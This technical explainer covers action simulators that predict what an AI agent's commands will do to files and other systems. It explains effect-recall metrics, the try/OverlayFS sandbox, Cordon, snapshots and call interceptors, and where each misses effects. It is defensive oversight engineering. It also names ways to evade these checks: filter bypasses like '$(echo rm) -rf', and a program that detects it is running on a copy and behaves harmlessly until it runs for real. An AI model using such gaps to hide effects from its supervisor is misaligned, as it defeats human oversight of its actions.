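# Action simulators for AI agents: how well they predict what an action does to files and other systems

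## What an action simulator predicts and how its accuracy is measured

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by editing files, running programs, changing database records or sending messages. An action simulator predicts what a proposed action would do to the real system before the agent takes it. The agent can use the prediction to choose a different action, and a supervisor (a person or another model that approves or refuses each step) can use it to stop a bad one. Narrower versions of this idea have existed for a long time. Terraform, a program that manages cloud infrastructure, has a `plan` command that lists what a run would create, alter or destroy, and many command-line tools have a dry run mode that reports what the tool would do without doing it. These work because the tool's developers knew everything it could change. An agent can run almost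 any program on the machine, including scripts it has just written, and no existing dry run covers all of them.

### From a tool call to a changed file

The model produces only text. To act, it emits a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its arguments. A program around the model, called the harness, executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes sessions that run through hundreds of these cycles. The harnesses it examines offer built-in tools that each do one fixed thing, such as writing a named file, and a shell tool that passes a string to the shell, the program that interprets command lines.

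A call to a file-writing tool includes the path and the new contents, so anyone can tell from the call what it will do. The effect of a shell command, however, also depends on the files, processes, dependencies, permissions and resource limits in place when it starts. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work through the command line, calls these conditions the runtime.

The shell rewrites a command's arguments before running it. *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, lists seven ways this happens. For example, the shell replaces `~` with the user's home directory, `$v` with the value of a variable, and `*.t` with the names of matching files, and it splits unquoted values at spaces. If `X` holds `my path/`, then `rm $X` tries to delete `my` and `path/` instead of `my path/`.

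Their main example is a 2015 bug in the Linux updater for Steam, Valve's game store. The script ended with `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, which was meant to empty Steam's folder. The script looked up that folder's location 342 lines earlier. When the lookup failed, the variable stayed empty and the command became `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete. The text of the `rm` line is the same whether the lookup succeeds or fails. bit-tech's *Steam for Linux hit by file-deletion bug* reported that one user lost every file he owned, including those on the 3 TB external drive where he kept his backups.

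A command's effect also depends on the files already present. `mv b x.txt` is a harmless rename unless `x.txt` already exists, in which case it overwrites that file. Many commands also run code stored elsewhere. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that removes build products and compiles again, following instructions in the project's Makefile. In one of the paper's two workspaces, the Makefile's `clean` step deletes `build/`, but in the other it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. In another task, the user asks the agent to deploy a project by running `./tool`, a compiled program. The agent runs exactly that command, and the program also overwrites a source file.

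Harnesses commonly guard the shell with filters that match the command string against patterns. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that such filters contributed to 52 of them. Many strings have the same effect, so someone who blocks `rm` must also think of `unlink`, `find -delete` and Python's `os.remove`. A single string can also have many effects.

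### Surfaces, adapters and shadow state

A *surface* is a kind of system that an agent can change, such as a filesystem, database, cloud account or mailbox. An *effect* is one change that an action makes to a surface, such as a file deleted or a message sent. Research on coding agents mostly concerns files, but other agents mostly change other surfaces. *LedgerAgent* (2026) uses the term "environment-changing tool call" for updating an order, issuing a refund or changing a reservation, each of which is an effect here.

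An *adapter* is the part of a simulator that models one surface. The Python package *consequence*, which shows what a Python program would do without carrying out its actions, has separate adapters for files, processes, network connections and SQLite databases. The SQLite adapter gives the program an in-memory copy of the real database, so the program can insert a row and then find it while the file on disk stays unchanged. That copy is a *shadow state*, the simulator's own copy or model of a surface, on which it makes the predicted changes. *Gecko* (2026), a simulator for tool calls, uses a structured description of the system's state as its shadow state and instructs a language model to update it whenever a call creates, modifies or deletes something.

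A simulator needs a shadow state because programs often read back what they have just written. If the simulator discards those writes, the program fails to find its own file and takes a branch it would not take in reality. The simulator then reports the effects of that branch.

Most real actions affect several surfaces. A deployment script might copy files, alter a table and call a web service. If the simulator has no adapter for the web service, its report omits that part, and readers can't distinguish the omission from a prediction of no effect. According to its documentation, an early version of *consequence* kept running when one of its interceptors failed to install, and so reported a clean plan for a program that dropped a database table. The current version stops with an error instead. Any report of predicted effects should list the surfaces the simulator monitored.

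### Three ways to predict

The most direct method is to run the action on a copy. Caper, built by Wu and colleagues, takes a snapshot of the agent's container, runs the command there with networking off, and gives an approving model a short report of what changed. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot. A simulator can instead compute the result from rules. SaSh, an analyser built by Lazarek and colleagues, never runs the command. For `rm`, it applies a hand-written specification to a model of the filesystem, under which the paths the command names no longer exist if it succeeds. A third method uses a language model to predict the result. Most papers call this kind of learned simulator a "world model". *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey, writes the classical form as $\hat{s}_{t+1} = \mathcal{WM}(s_t, a_t)$, where the model takes the current state and an action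 and returns a predicted next state. Predictions can be wrong because a copy differs from the original, because a rule is missing or too coarse, or because a language model, as Wu and colleagues point out, gives the call's expected effect, which may differ from what the code does. Some simulators combine methods. For example, *consequence* runs the real program but intercepts the functions through which it would reach the disk.

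### Output, exit code and lasting change

A simulator might predict three results of a command: the text it prints, its exit code (by convention, 0 for success and any other number for failure), and any lasting changes it makes. A simulator's score on one of these does not establish its accuracy on the others.

Agents usually see only a command's printed output and exit code. The shell tool described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) returns these two things, and its description says that it does not track which files the command changed. The description recommends running `git status` or `git diff` afterwards, but Git, the version-control program, does not cover files outside the repository and skips those the user has told it to ignore. Zhong and colleagues say these are often the sensitive ones.

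A simulator can predict a command's output and exit code correctly without predicting its effect on files. For `rm -f -r p`, *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule with two separate claims: if `p` exists beforehand, then afterwards `p` does not exist, *and* the exit code is 0. If `p` never existed, the command still prints nothing and returns 0. A simulator that answered "no output, exit code 0" to every such command would therefore be right about both nearly every time, without predicting what was deleted.

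A simulator can also predict every file correctly and still fail an exact match on the output, for example because it gets wrong the number of seconds that a test run prints. Exit codes can also hide failures. When a shell pipes one command into another, it returns the exit code of the last command by default, even if an earlier one failed.

This matters most for learned simulators, because their builders mostly test them on text. For example, in a benchmark prompt reproduced in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the model must give the exact output of a terminal. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) found that one such model predicted exit codes with 91% accuracy and output with 48%. They did not score lasting changes, so the 91% does not measure how well the model predicts changes to the filesystem. Printed output still deserves its own score, because the agent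 reads it to choose its next action. But most harm comes from lasting changes and from data that leaves the machine, so the measures below cover those.

### Recall and precision

Let $P$ be the set of effects that the simulator predicts for an action, and $R$ the set of effects that really happen. An effect in $R$ but not in $P$ is a *missed effect*. An effect in $P$ but not in $R$ is a *phantom effect*. Two ratios summarise them:

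$$\text{recall} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|R|} \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|P \cap R|}{|P|}$$

Recall is the share of real effects that the simulator predicted, so missed effects lower it. Precision is the share of predicted effects that really happen, so phantom effects lower it. These are standard measures. *M^3-Bench* (2025), for example, uses them to compare the tool calls an agent made with those it should have made. Both are necessary because a simulator that predicts that every file on the disk may change has perfect recall for files but is useless.

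*Fidelity* means how closely predicted effects match real ones over a stated set of actions and conditions, and a published fidelity figure may be only precision or only recall. *consequence* comes with a check that runs a program twice from identical copies, once as a plan and once for real. In the example output in its documentation, the plan predicted all 13 real effects, a recall of 100%. The check also prints the total numbers of predicted and real effects, but not the precision.

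Using these formulas requires deciding, among other things, when two effects count as the same. If the simulator predicts "`settings.json` modified" and the real run modifies that file but leaves it with quite different contents, the effects match by path but not by contents. Wu and colleagues found some evidence that contents matter. When they removed the lines showing how each file's text had changed from Caper's reports, harmful outcomes rose from 7.8% to 13.7% of their 102 dangerous tasks. That is only six more tasks, with one run of each, though the rise was steepest where the harmful code was in a compiled program that the approver could not read (4.2% to 20.8%).

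Another choice is whether to count every operation or only the net change. A demonstration script in the *consequence* documentation writes a configuration file and then deletes the folder that contains it. A list of operations would include both the write and the deletion. *NaSh* (2025), a proposed shell with safeguards for commands that a language model writes, would produce its "effect summary" by comparing the disk before and after, which would show only the deletion. $P$ and $R$ must follow the same convention, or differences in counting will be scored as phantom effects.

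Then there is averaging. Suppose a test set has one package installation that creates 990 files, all of which the simulator predicts, and ten small commands with one effect each, all of which it misses. Pooled over all effects, recall is 990/1000, or 99%. Averaged over the eleven actions, it is 1/11, or about 9%. Neither figure is wrong, but someone deciding whether to let an agent run small commands unattended wants the second. (For an action that really changes nothing, recall is 0/0, and the tester has to say how those actions count.)

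### A score of 80%, twice

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy old logs, and the agent proposes a script. When run, the script deletes three log files, writes a summary of them, and overwrites `settings.json` with default values. The simulator predicts the three deletions and the summary. It does not predict the change to `settings.json`, and it predicts a temporary directory that never appears.

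| Effect | Really happens | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| delete `a.log` | yes | yes |
| delete `b.log` | yes | yes |
| delete `c.log` | yes | yes |
| write `summary.txt` | yes | yes |
| overwrite `settings.json` | yes | no |
| create a temporary directory | no | yes |

$R$ and $P$ each have five members and share four, so recall and precision are both 4/5, or 80%. A supervisor who reads this prediction sees three deletions that the user asked for, a summary and a stray directory. The supervisor approves the action, and the user's settings are lost. This is a *false clearance*, a harmful action judged harmless because the simulator missed its harmful effect.

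If the simulator instead predicts the effect on `settings.json` and misses the deletion of `c.log`, recall and precision are again 80%. But this time the supervisor sees the one effect that matters, and the error does no harm because the user wanted that log deleted anyway.

The obvious repair is to give each effect $e$ a weight $w(e)$ for the harm of missing it, and to compute recall over weights:

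$$\text{weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{e \in P \cap R} w(e)}{\sum_{e \in R} w(e)}$$

If `settings.json` has a weight of 16 and the other four real effects have a weight of 1 each, the simulator that misses `settings.json` scores 4/20, or 20%, and the one that misses `c.log` scores 19/20, or 95%.

The weight of an effect has to depend on what the file contains and what the user asked for, as well as on the kind of operation. Deleting a folder can be the requested task in one session and a disaster in another. A program can identify the kind of operation automatically, and *consequence* grades effects this way, as read, create, modify, destroy or external, where external covers anything that reaches a system the user does not own. These grades are a reasonable way to sort a list for a human reader, but they treat deleting a log as more serious than overwriting `settings.json`, when for this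 script the overwrite is worse. Overwriting is not the milder operation in general either. Among the 207 reports in which Zhong and colleagues found actual harm or a demonstrated attack, writes were the most common operation at 44%, ahead of deletions at 39% and leaked secrets at 17%.

The weight should also reflect reversibility, which depends partly on the surroundings. A deleted file can be restored in about a minute if Git has a committed copy, but it is lost if it was the only copy. Among the reports where Zhong and colleagues could judge reversibility, the harm was easy to undo in 31%, took substantial effort to undo in 29%, and could not be fully undone in 40%. Leaking a password, for example, can't be undone. A backup helps only if the same action can't reach it, as the Steam user with the external drive found out. Somebody also has to notice the harm in time. Among the reports where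 the user's awareness was known, the affected user found out only later in 10% and never found out in another 8%.

Even weighted recall is an average, so in a test with a thousand harmless actions, failing to predict one wiped home directory will barely lower it unless that effect has an enormous weight. Testers should therefore also count the missed effects that were both harmful and irreversible, and list each one next to the percentages.

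## Running a command on a copy of the filesystem

A simulator that runs each command on a copy of the filesystem doesn't have to work out in advance what the command will do. The real program makes the changes, whether it is `rm`, a Makefile or a compiled file that nobody can read, and the simulator only has to list them and keep them off the real disk. Making the copy is the hard part, because duplicating a whole disk before every command would take far too long, and even a perfect duplicate leaves out everything on the machine that isn't a file.

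*Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Linux tool called `try` that solves the first problem and part of the second. When a user puts `try` in front of a command, as in `try sh tidy.sh`, it runs the command, lists the files that were created, modified or deleted, and prompts the user to choose whether to apply those changes to the real disk.

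### How `try` builds the copy

`try` uses OverlayFS, a Linux kernel feature that shows a program two directories as if they were one. The lower layer holds the real files, and the upper layer starts empty and receives every change. `try` copies no files at the start, so a full disk takes no longer to set up than an empty one. In a benchmark that searched 100 directories of 10,000 files each, `try` was 225.7 times faster than Docker, which had to create a container and copy the input into it.

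Before the command starts, `try` does the following:

1. It creates temporary directories for the upper layer, for OverlayFS's own bookkeeping, and for the file tree that the command will see.
2. It enters new namespaces. A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of one kind of resource. In the new user namespace `try` appears to be the administrator, so it can mount filesystems without a password. The new mount namespace hides those mounts from the rest of the machine, and the new process namespace hides outside processes from the command.
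3. It mounts one overlay for each top-level directory, such as `/home`, `/etc` and `/usr`. A single overlay over `/` would fail, because the upper layer would lie inside the lower one, and OverlayFS forbids that.
4. It adds a fresh `/proc`, where Linux lists running processes, and a few simple devices such as `/dev/null`.
5. It makes this tree the command's root directory and runs the command there.

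OverlayFS works inside a user namespace only on Linux 5.11 or later, according to *Do, or do not. There is no try*, binpash's project page on GitHub.

### One write and one deletion

Suppose the log-tidying script from the previous section runs under `try` in `/home/ana/app`. It first reads `settings.json`. The kernel looks for that path in the upper layer, finds nothing, and returns the real file from the lower layer.

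The script then opens `settings.json` for writing, which triggers a step that Brown calls copy-up in *Overlay Filesystem*, part of the Linux kernel's documentation. The kernel creates the parent directories in the upper layer, creates a file there with the same owner, permissions and modification time, and copies the contents across. The script overwrites this copy, so the real file keeps its old contents.

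Copy-up copies the whole file to the upper layer when a program opens it for writing, even if the program then changes nothing. Appending one line to a 40 GB file can therefore mean copying 40 GB first. A simulator that reported every file in the upper layer as modified would report some changes that never happened, so it should compare each file's contents with the original.

Next the script deletes `a.log`. That file exists only in the lower layer, which the overlay must not change, so the kernel places a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer under the same name. When the script looks up `a.log` again, the kernel finds the whiteout first and reports that no such file exists.

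| Path | Lower layer (real disk) | Upper layer | What the script sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| `settings.json` | old contents | new contents | new contents |
| `a.log` | the log | whiteout | no such file |
| `summary.txt` | nothing | the summary | the summary |
| `notes.txt` | the notes | nothing | the notes |

`try` lists the command's effects by reading only the upper layer. A file there that also exists in the lower layer was modified, a file that doesn't was created, and a whiteout marks a deletion. If the command deletes a directory and makes a new one with the same name, the kernel marks the new one "opaque" to hide the old one's contents. The list gives the net change, but with the option `-t`, `try` also traces the command's requests to the kernel and logs, in order, which files it opened and which it looked for but didn't find.

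### Commit or discard

To discard the changes, `try` throws away the upper layer. To commit them, it walks through that layer from the top down, moves each new or changed file into place on the real disk, and deletes every file that has a whiteout.

Committing applies the file changes already made in the copy instead of running the command again. The changes the supervisor approved are therefore the ones that reach the disk, even if the command picks random names or checks the clock. A simulator that discards its copy and then runs the command for real can't guarantee this, because the second run may go differently. If the command misbehaved because it was running in a copy, committing still applies the resulting file changes, but the supervisor has seen them in the list.

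Agents usually run several commands in a row. `try` supports this by saving a set of changes under a name (`-N`) and starting a later command on top of it (`-L`). Each command then starts from the results of the earlier ones, and all of them can run before anyone approves the changes.

The user can also commit some changes and reject others. This is risky because it may leave the filesystem in a state that no run of the command would have produced. `try` prints a warning if, for example, the user commits a file without the directory it belongs in, but it cannot detect that a program has been committed without its new configuration file.

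### How well the committed result matched a plain run

Lamprou and colleagues ran 25 benchmarks with and without `try` and compared checksums of the whole filesystem tree afterwards. A checksum is a short code computed from data, and different data almost never produce the same one. The benchmarks were five scripts written by ChatGPT, five longer shell programs, five Git repositories with harmful code in the hooks that run before a commit, five commands with a dry run mode, and five standard utilities. Printed output and side effects matched in all 25. An earlier draft, *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Ef*, calls the tool `ef` and reports 23 benchmarks, also without a mismatch. Four of those were npm package installations that each created more than 7,000 files. The final paper drops them and adds the dry run group and a compilation job.

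For commands in the dry run group, `try` listed the same effects as each command's own dry run, with two exceptions. The first differed only in wording, since `rename` prints `a -> b`, while `try` prints that `a` was deleted and `b` created. The second was `rsync`, a file-copying program. When the user asks it to write its report to a log file, its dry run leaves out effects that `try` reports. Running the program on a copy therefore exposed effects that a dry run written by the tool's own developers had missed.

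Commands took 1.0 to 8.3 times as long under `try` as they did when run directly. The ChatGPT scripts, the group closest to what an agent runs, took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long. The high ratios came from short commands such as `cp`, where setting up the copy takes most of the time. A command that creates no files takes about 165 milliseconds under `try`. These figures exclude the dry run group, where `try` took 4.9 to 82.6 times as long as the command's own dry run. In that group, `try` averaged 0.26 seconds and the dry runs averaged 0.03 seconds, a small difference for an agent that waits several seconds for its model.

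This is good evidence that `try` handles commands that change local files and then finish, but weaker evidence about agent commands in general. Lamprou and colleagues chose the benchmarks, and even if they had drawn 25 commands at random, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 11% (at 95% confidence). The five utilities cover 1,562 separate invocations, but 1,408 of those are of `sed`, a text editor for scripts. As the paper describes them, none of the benchmarks starts a long-running service, switches to another user or writes to a hardware device.

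Lamprou and colleagues also do not specify which file properties their checksums covered. One benchmark only updates the timestamps of 10,000 files, so a checksum of file contents alone would match even if `try` had lost every timestamp.

### Where an overlay behaves unlike a disk

Brown describes OverlayFS as mostly compliant with POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems follow. A program that runs into one of the exceptions may follow a code path it would not follow on the real disk.

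Renaming a directory is the exception a deployment script is most likely to hit. Such a script often renames the old directory `site` to `site.old` and puts a new one in its place. If `site` comes from the lower layer, the rename fails by default with the error Linux uses for moves between two filesystems. This is still the default in a more recent edition of the Linux kernel documentation. The `mv` command handles the error by copying the whole tree, so a shell script still gets the right result, but more slowly. A program that calls the rename function directly, as Python's `os.rename` does, may stop with an error, and the simulator then predicts a failed deployment where the real one would succeed. The kernel option `redirect_dir` makes the rename work by copying up the directory without its contents and recording its original location. A simulator that turns this on must use that record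 when it lists changes.

`try` adds more boundaries of this kind because it gives each top-level directory its own overlay. Renaming even a single file from `/var` to `/srv` therefore fails inside the copy, although it would work on a machine with one disk.

Hard links cause a less noticeable error. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so a change made through one name shows up under the other. Copy-up breaks the link unless the kernel's `index` option is on. The changed name then refers to the copy in the upper layer, while the other name still refers to the old contents. Some package managers, such as pnpm, store each package file once and hard-link it into every project that uses it. If an installation script edits one of those files in place on the real disk, the file changes for every project. In the overlay, the same edit is listed under only one path, so the changes to the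 other projects are missed effects. A commit then breaks the link on the real disk too, because `try` replaces the old file with a new one.

Programs can also identify a file by its inode number and the device number of the filesystem it is on. On an ordinary disk, both numbers stay the same for the life of the file. In an overlay whose layers are on different filesystems, both can change, for instance at copy-up. A log collector that recognises files by inode number could mistake a copied-up log for a new one and send all its lines again. The numbers stay stable if all layers share one filesystem or if the overlay uses the `xino` option. According to the Linux kernel documentation, an overlay using `xino` reverts to numbers that can change when the inode numbers grow too large.

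Device numbers can produce a much worse error with `try`. For example, `find / -xdev -name '*.log' -delete` deletes every log on the main disk. The `-xdev` option keeps `find` off other disks, which it recognises by their different device numbers. Inside `try`, every top-level directory is a separate mount with its own device number, so `find` should stop at each one and delete nothing. The supervisor would see an empty list. If the supervisor then let the command run outside `try`, it would delete every log on the disk. This follows from how `try` arranges its mounts, and none of the 25 benchmarks would have revealed it.

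OverlayFS can behave differently from the real filesystem when a file is already open at copy-up. Many search engines and embedded databases have one process read a file through a memory mapping while another updates it on disk. If the reader mapped the file from the lower layer before the first change, it keeps reading the old contents. Linux normally blocks writes to a program file while the program is running, but OverlayFS allows them if the running file comes from the lower layer. A program that updates itself by overwriting its own file therefore succeeds in the copy but would fail on the real filesystem, and everything it does after that point is a phantom effect. OverlayFS also doesn't update the last-access time of files in the lower layer, so a clean-up script that deletes files nobody has read lately may delete more in the copy than it would on the real disk.

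The last case is a disk mounted inside a directory, such as an external drive at `/home/ana/backup`. OverlayFS ignores anything mounted inside its lower layer, so an overlay of `/home` would show the folder underneath the drive, which is usually empty. A prediction made by running the Steam script in this copy would leave out the backup drive. `try` avoids this by placing the overlay on top of mergerfs, a program that combines a directory and the disks mounted in it into a single view. The drive's files then appear, but they seem to be on the same filesystem as the rest of the directory. As a result, `rm -r --one-file-system` would delete them in the copy, even though it would skip them on the real system.

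Setting up nested mounts can also simply fail. In a bug report on GitHub, a user saved the changes from one run of `try` and started a second run on top of them. The overlay for `/users` did not mount, `try` printed a warning and carried on, and the user's working directory did not exist inside the copy. A simulator should stop at that point, since any prediction it makes is about a different machine. (It also needs the real files to hold still: Brown calls an overlay's behaviour undefined if somebody changes the files beneath it while it is mounted.)

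### What a copy of the files leaves out

A network request made inside the copy reaches the real network. In the README for `try`, the developers warn users not to run commands they don't already trust, because the tool allows all network calls. If a command sends an email, discarding the upper layer does not undo that, and if the supervisor approves the command by running it again, the email is sent twice. The `-x` option turns the network off, but then `npm install` fails at the download and the prediction contains none of the thousands of files the installation would have created. Lamprou and colleagues report that several students wrapped whole agent sessions in `try` anyway, including sessions that used web pages, email and messaging services. The students could still check the changes to local files, but the list of changes did not cover the messages.

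A command run in the copy can still change real data through a service that was already running on the machine. If it sends a `DELETE` to a database server outside the copy, the server changes its real data files and the upper layer stays empty. Commands that act on processes may instead have no effect in the copy. `pkill node` stops every process called `node`, but in the new process namespace it finds none of the ones outside, so the prediction would omit, for example, a Node web server that the command would really kill.

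Lamprou and colleagues list hardware devices and pseudo-filesystems among the tool's weak points. A pseudo-filesystem is a directory such as `/proc` whose "files" are kernel settings and statistics. The copy contains only a few simple devices, so a command that writes an image to a USB stick will not find the stick.

They also describe some side effects of the user namespace. The command appears to run as the administrator, and Linux lets the administrator write to files marked read-only, so a script that would fail on a protected file in reality succeeds in the copy. Programs such as npm also behave differently when they appear to be running as the administrator. But the command can't switch to another user or work on other users' files, so anything that depends on `su` or on creating accounts may fail.

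These are all accidents, which are what `try` is meant for. Lamprou and colleagues explicitly exclude programs designed to get around `try`. Such a program could detect from its mounts that it was running on a copy and do nothing harmful until it ran on the real filesystem.

### Refusing or recording what the copy cannot hold

A simulator can refuse to run an action that would reach beyond the copy. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in some cases. The system sits between an agent and its tools and treats all the tool calls in one task as a single transaction, which it commits or cancels as a whole.

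Cordon builds its shadow state without OverlayFS. For each command, it copies the working tree into a temporary directory and adds the changes still pending from earlier steps. The command can write only there. Cordon then compares snapshots to find the files that the command created, modified or deleted, and those whose permissions it changed. It stores these changes as a list that maps each path to a saved file or a deletion mark. The method works on both macOS and Linux and avoids the oddities of overlays, but start-up time grows with the size of the tree.

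To save time, the snapshots skip directories that change a lot, including `.git` and `node_modules`. This seems like a bad tradeoff for a simulator. One of the Makefiles that Wu and colleagues used deletes `.git/`, and comparing snapshots that skip this directory can't reveal the deletion.

Cordon blocks network access by default. A tool that declares that it needs access gets a proxy with a list of permitted hosts. Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox until Cordon has checked the whole task. Some tools, such as plugins that do not describe their own effects, change things that Cordon can neither copy nor hold back. Cordon either blocks calls to these tools or lets them run and records that they crossed the boundary.

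Blocking the call protects the real system but doesn't predict what the call would have done. Recording the call as it runs helps with repairs later, but the supervisor needs the information beforehand. A simulator built on this design should report any effects it can't predict before the action runs, for example as "contacts the billing service, effects unknown".

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that they had built to end in a harmful effect. An unprotected agent committed all 45, and Cordon stopped all 45 before commit. This mostly tests Cordon's rules about what to allow. Their rollback test is a better test of the shadow state. They scripted five agent runs that go wrong, undid each one and checked whether work could continue. After Cordon discarded its shadow state, no differences remained, and work resumed in 15 of 15 trials. After `git reset`, a median of 73 differences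 remained and work resumed in none. Adding `git clean` brought that to 12 of 15, and the failures came from the run that had altered file permissions, which Git does not fully restore. Five scripts is a small test, but it shows that a copy has to keep more than file contents. On subsets of two ordinary agent benchmarks, agents scored about the same with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on one, and 100% for both on the other), so the copy did not often interfere with normal work.

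### Copying processes as well as files

Another response to the gaps is to copy more of the environment. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, has released StateFork, which gives agents one set of commands to build an environment, run something in it, take a snapshot and restore it. A backend takes the snapshots. It can be a container system such as Docker, a virtual machine, or DAPLab's own program, Waypoint. A simulator would take a snapshot, run the proposed command in the live environment, check what changed and restore the snapshot. If the command kills a development server inside the environment, the server actually stops, and restoring the snapshot brings it back.

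| Kind of copy | What it holds | What it leaves out or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Overlay (`try`) | files | outside processes, devices, remote systems |
| Saved container image (Docker) | files, including installed packages | shell variables, running services, background jobs, open connections |
| Virtual machine snapshot | the whole guest machine, with its memory | remote systems; large and slow |
| Waypoint | files, processes, the shell and its terminal | remote systems |

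DAPLab's developers say they underestimated the terminal, where agents often set things up in one command and rely on them in the next. For example, an agent may change directory, export a variable or activate a Python environment. Suppose an agent has set `BUILD` to the path of its build folder and then proposes `rm -rf "$BUILD/"*`. If the restored copy has every file but has lost the variable, the simulator predicts that the command will delete the whole disk, as in the Steam bug. Here the deletion is a phantom effect, because the real command would only delete files in the build folder. Losing other variables could cause errors that are harder to notice.

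DAPLab compared backends by running the same search method with each one on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. The method let the agent return to a snapshot and try another approach. Running the agent 20 times from scratch and keeping the best attempt solved under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours. Searching with Docker snapshots did about as well, and a Podman backend that saved files and process memory but not the terminal did worse. Waypoint matched the result of the 20 attempts in under ten minutes and eventually solved more tasks. DAPLab attributes Podman's poor result partly to agents confused by the missing terminal state, but Podman's snapshots were also slower, and the comparison doesn't separate the two causes. The comparison also measures solved tasks rather than fidelity, and Waypoint's own developers ran it.

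A process snapshot can be used to restore an earlier state, but it does not list an action's effects. Two images of a program's memory differ in millions of ways that mean nothing to a supervisor. A simulator still needs something like an adapter for processes to turn those differences into a statement such as "the server on port 3000 stopped".

Restoring a snapshot rewinds only the local machine. If the command deleted a record in a hosted database, the record stays deleted, and the restored program may continue as though the record still existed. DAPLab acknowledges that local snapshots are not enough for web services and is working with the company Veris.ai on that problem.

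## Predicting file changes from intercepted calls and written rules

A program changes files by calling functions, such as one that opens a file for writing or one that deletes it. A simulator can intercept those calls as the program makes them, instead of running the program on a copy of the disk. It can also predict the result without running the program, using written rules about what each command does. Neither method needs special mounts or a container, but each can miss changes made by calls or commands that aren't on its list.

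### Catching a Python program's calls

When a user starts a plan with the Python package *consequence*, the package replaces functions in Python's file, process, network and SQLite modules with its own versions. The user's program then actually runs, reading its configuration, evaluating its conditions and building its paths. If it opens `settings.json` for writing, the replacement function records an effect and sends the new contents to a copy-on-write layer, so the program can read back what it wrote. This layer works like OverlayFS but inside Python. When the program ends, the package restores the original functions and prints the effects.

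Each effect comes with the line of the user's code that caused it, so a supervisor who sees that a script would delete `config/` can go straight to that line. Comparing two disks can't show which line caused an effect.

*consequence* is a small open-source project at version 0.1.0. Its documentation includes two worked examples and a check that users can run on their own programs, so it illustrates the method well but is not established practice.

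### When a dry run throws writes away

A simpler dry run would record each write and then discard it. With a script like this one, that hides the most serious effect:

```python
import shutil
from pathlib import Path

shutil.copy("app.db", "backup.db")
if Path("backup.db").read_bytes() == Path("app.db").read_bytes():
    Path("app.db").unlink()
```

Suppose a script copies `app.db` over last week's `backup.db`, compares the two files, and deletes `app.db` if they match. In a real run, they match and the script deletes `app.db`. If a dry run discards the copy, the script compares `app.db` with last week's backup, finds a difference and stops. The dry run's report lists the overwritten backup but omits the deletion of the live database. With a copy-on-write layer, the script reads the new backup and deletes `app.db` within the simulation, so the simulator records the deletion.

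p-e-w's *maybe* (2016), a popular Linux tool that its developer no longer maintains, has this weakness. It pauses a program at each system call, which is a request to the kernel. If the call would change files, `maybe` logs it, replaces it with an invalid call that does nothing, and returns the code for success. In the README, p-e-w warns that a program can check whether its deletion worked and behave differently if it didn't, so a real run may not match the list.

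The same problem can arise with an agent's tool calls. *Foreguard*, a proxy that sits between an agent and its tools, executes read-only calls. It answers every other call with a success message without executing it. An agent that writes a file and then reads it will get the old contents, and may write the file again or change its plan. Foreguard can save the session and later execute the recorded changes, which would include any that the agent proposed only because an earlier write had not been executed.

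### Choosing where to intercept

Python's `shutil.rmtree`, which deletes a folder, calls `os.unlink` for each file in it. A simulator that intercepted only `shutil.rmtree` would miss the deletions of a program that calls `os.unlink` directly on each file. If it intercepted both functions, it would count the deletions made through `shutil.rmtree` twice. *consequence* intercepts `os.unlink`, so it counts each deletion once in either case.

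Lower layers also give less information about what an action means. At the kernel level, the SQL statement `DROP TABLE sessions` is a few writes to `app.db`, and a supervisor would learn very little from "`app.db` modified". For databases, *consequence* therefore uses a hook in SQLite. SQLite calls the hook while preparing each statement and passes it the operation and the table name, so the package can detect a deletion even when the SQL is unusual. Because this happens before SQLite has looked at any rows, the hook can't report how many a `DELETE` would remove. For child processes, the package records the command line, which is also easiest to read at the highest layer.

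The kernel layer covers programs in any language, but it produces a lot of noise. When Wu and colleagues traced a script that checks a project's dependencies, the raw trace was 165 KB, which Caper reduced to a 3.4 KB report. Caper removes the file accesses that the shell and the tracer make on their own, and keeps lasting file changes, connection attempts, printed output and reads of secrets.

Some tools look only at the name and arguments of the agent's tool call. *Claude::Agent::DryRun*, a Perl module, blocks the standard tools that write files. By default, it allows only shell commands on a permitted list, because its older pattern-matching method fails on commands such as `$(echo rm) -rf`, where the shell assembles the word `rm` itself. It also lets custom tools run by default, since it can't determine whether they write, so a dry run can make real changes.

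Foreguard has the opposite default and blocks any call that is not clearly read-only. Its developer compared its verdicts, based only on tool names, with the labels that tool authors had set on 63 tools. The verdicts matched the labels for 81% of the tools, and in all 12 disagreements Foreguard would have blocked a tool labelled as read-only. That is the safer kind of error, but the test relies on the authors' labels and leaves out 35 tools that had none. It also measures only whether Foreguard detects that a call changes something, not whether it predicts what the call changes.

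### What the interceptors miss

The interceptors in *consequence* run in the same process as the program, and they neither record nor stop code that bypasses them. The documentation's examples include a C extension that calls the kernel directly and a library that saved a reference to the original function before the session began. If such code deletes a file, it deletes the real one, even though the user believes the program is only planning. Under `try`, the same deletion would affect only the overlay. The package also lacks interceptors for some of Python's own ways of accessing the disk, such as memory-mapped files.

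Child processes are a bigger gap for agents. If a script starts `git push --force origin main`, the plan lists that command but not what it would change, because the interceptors can't intercept calls made by another program. The package plans only Python programs, but coding agents mostly propose shell commands.

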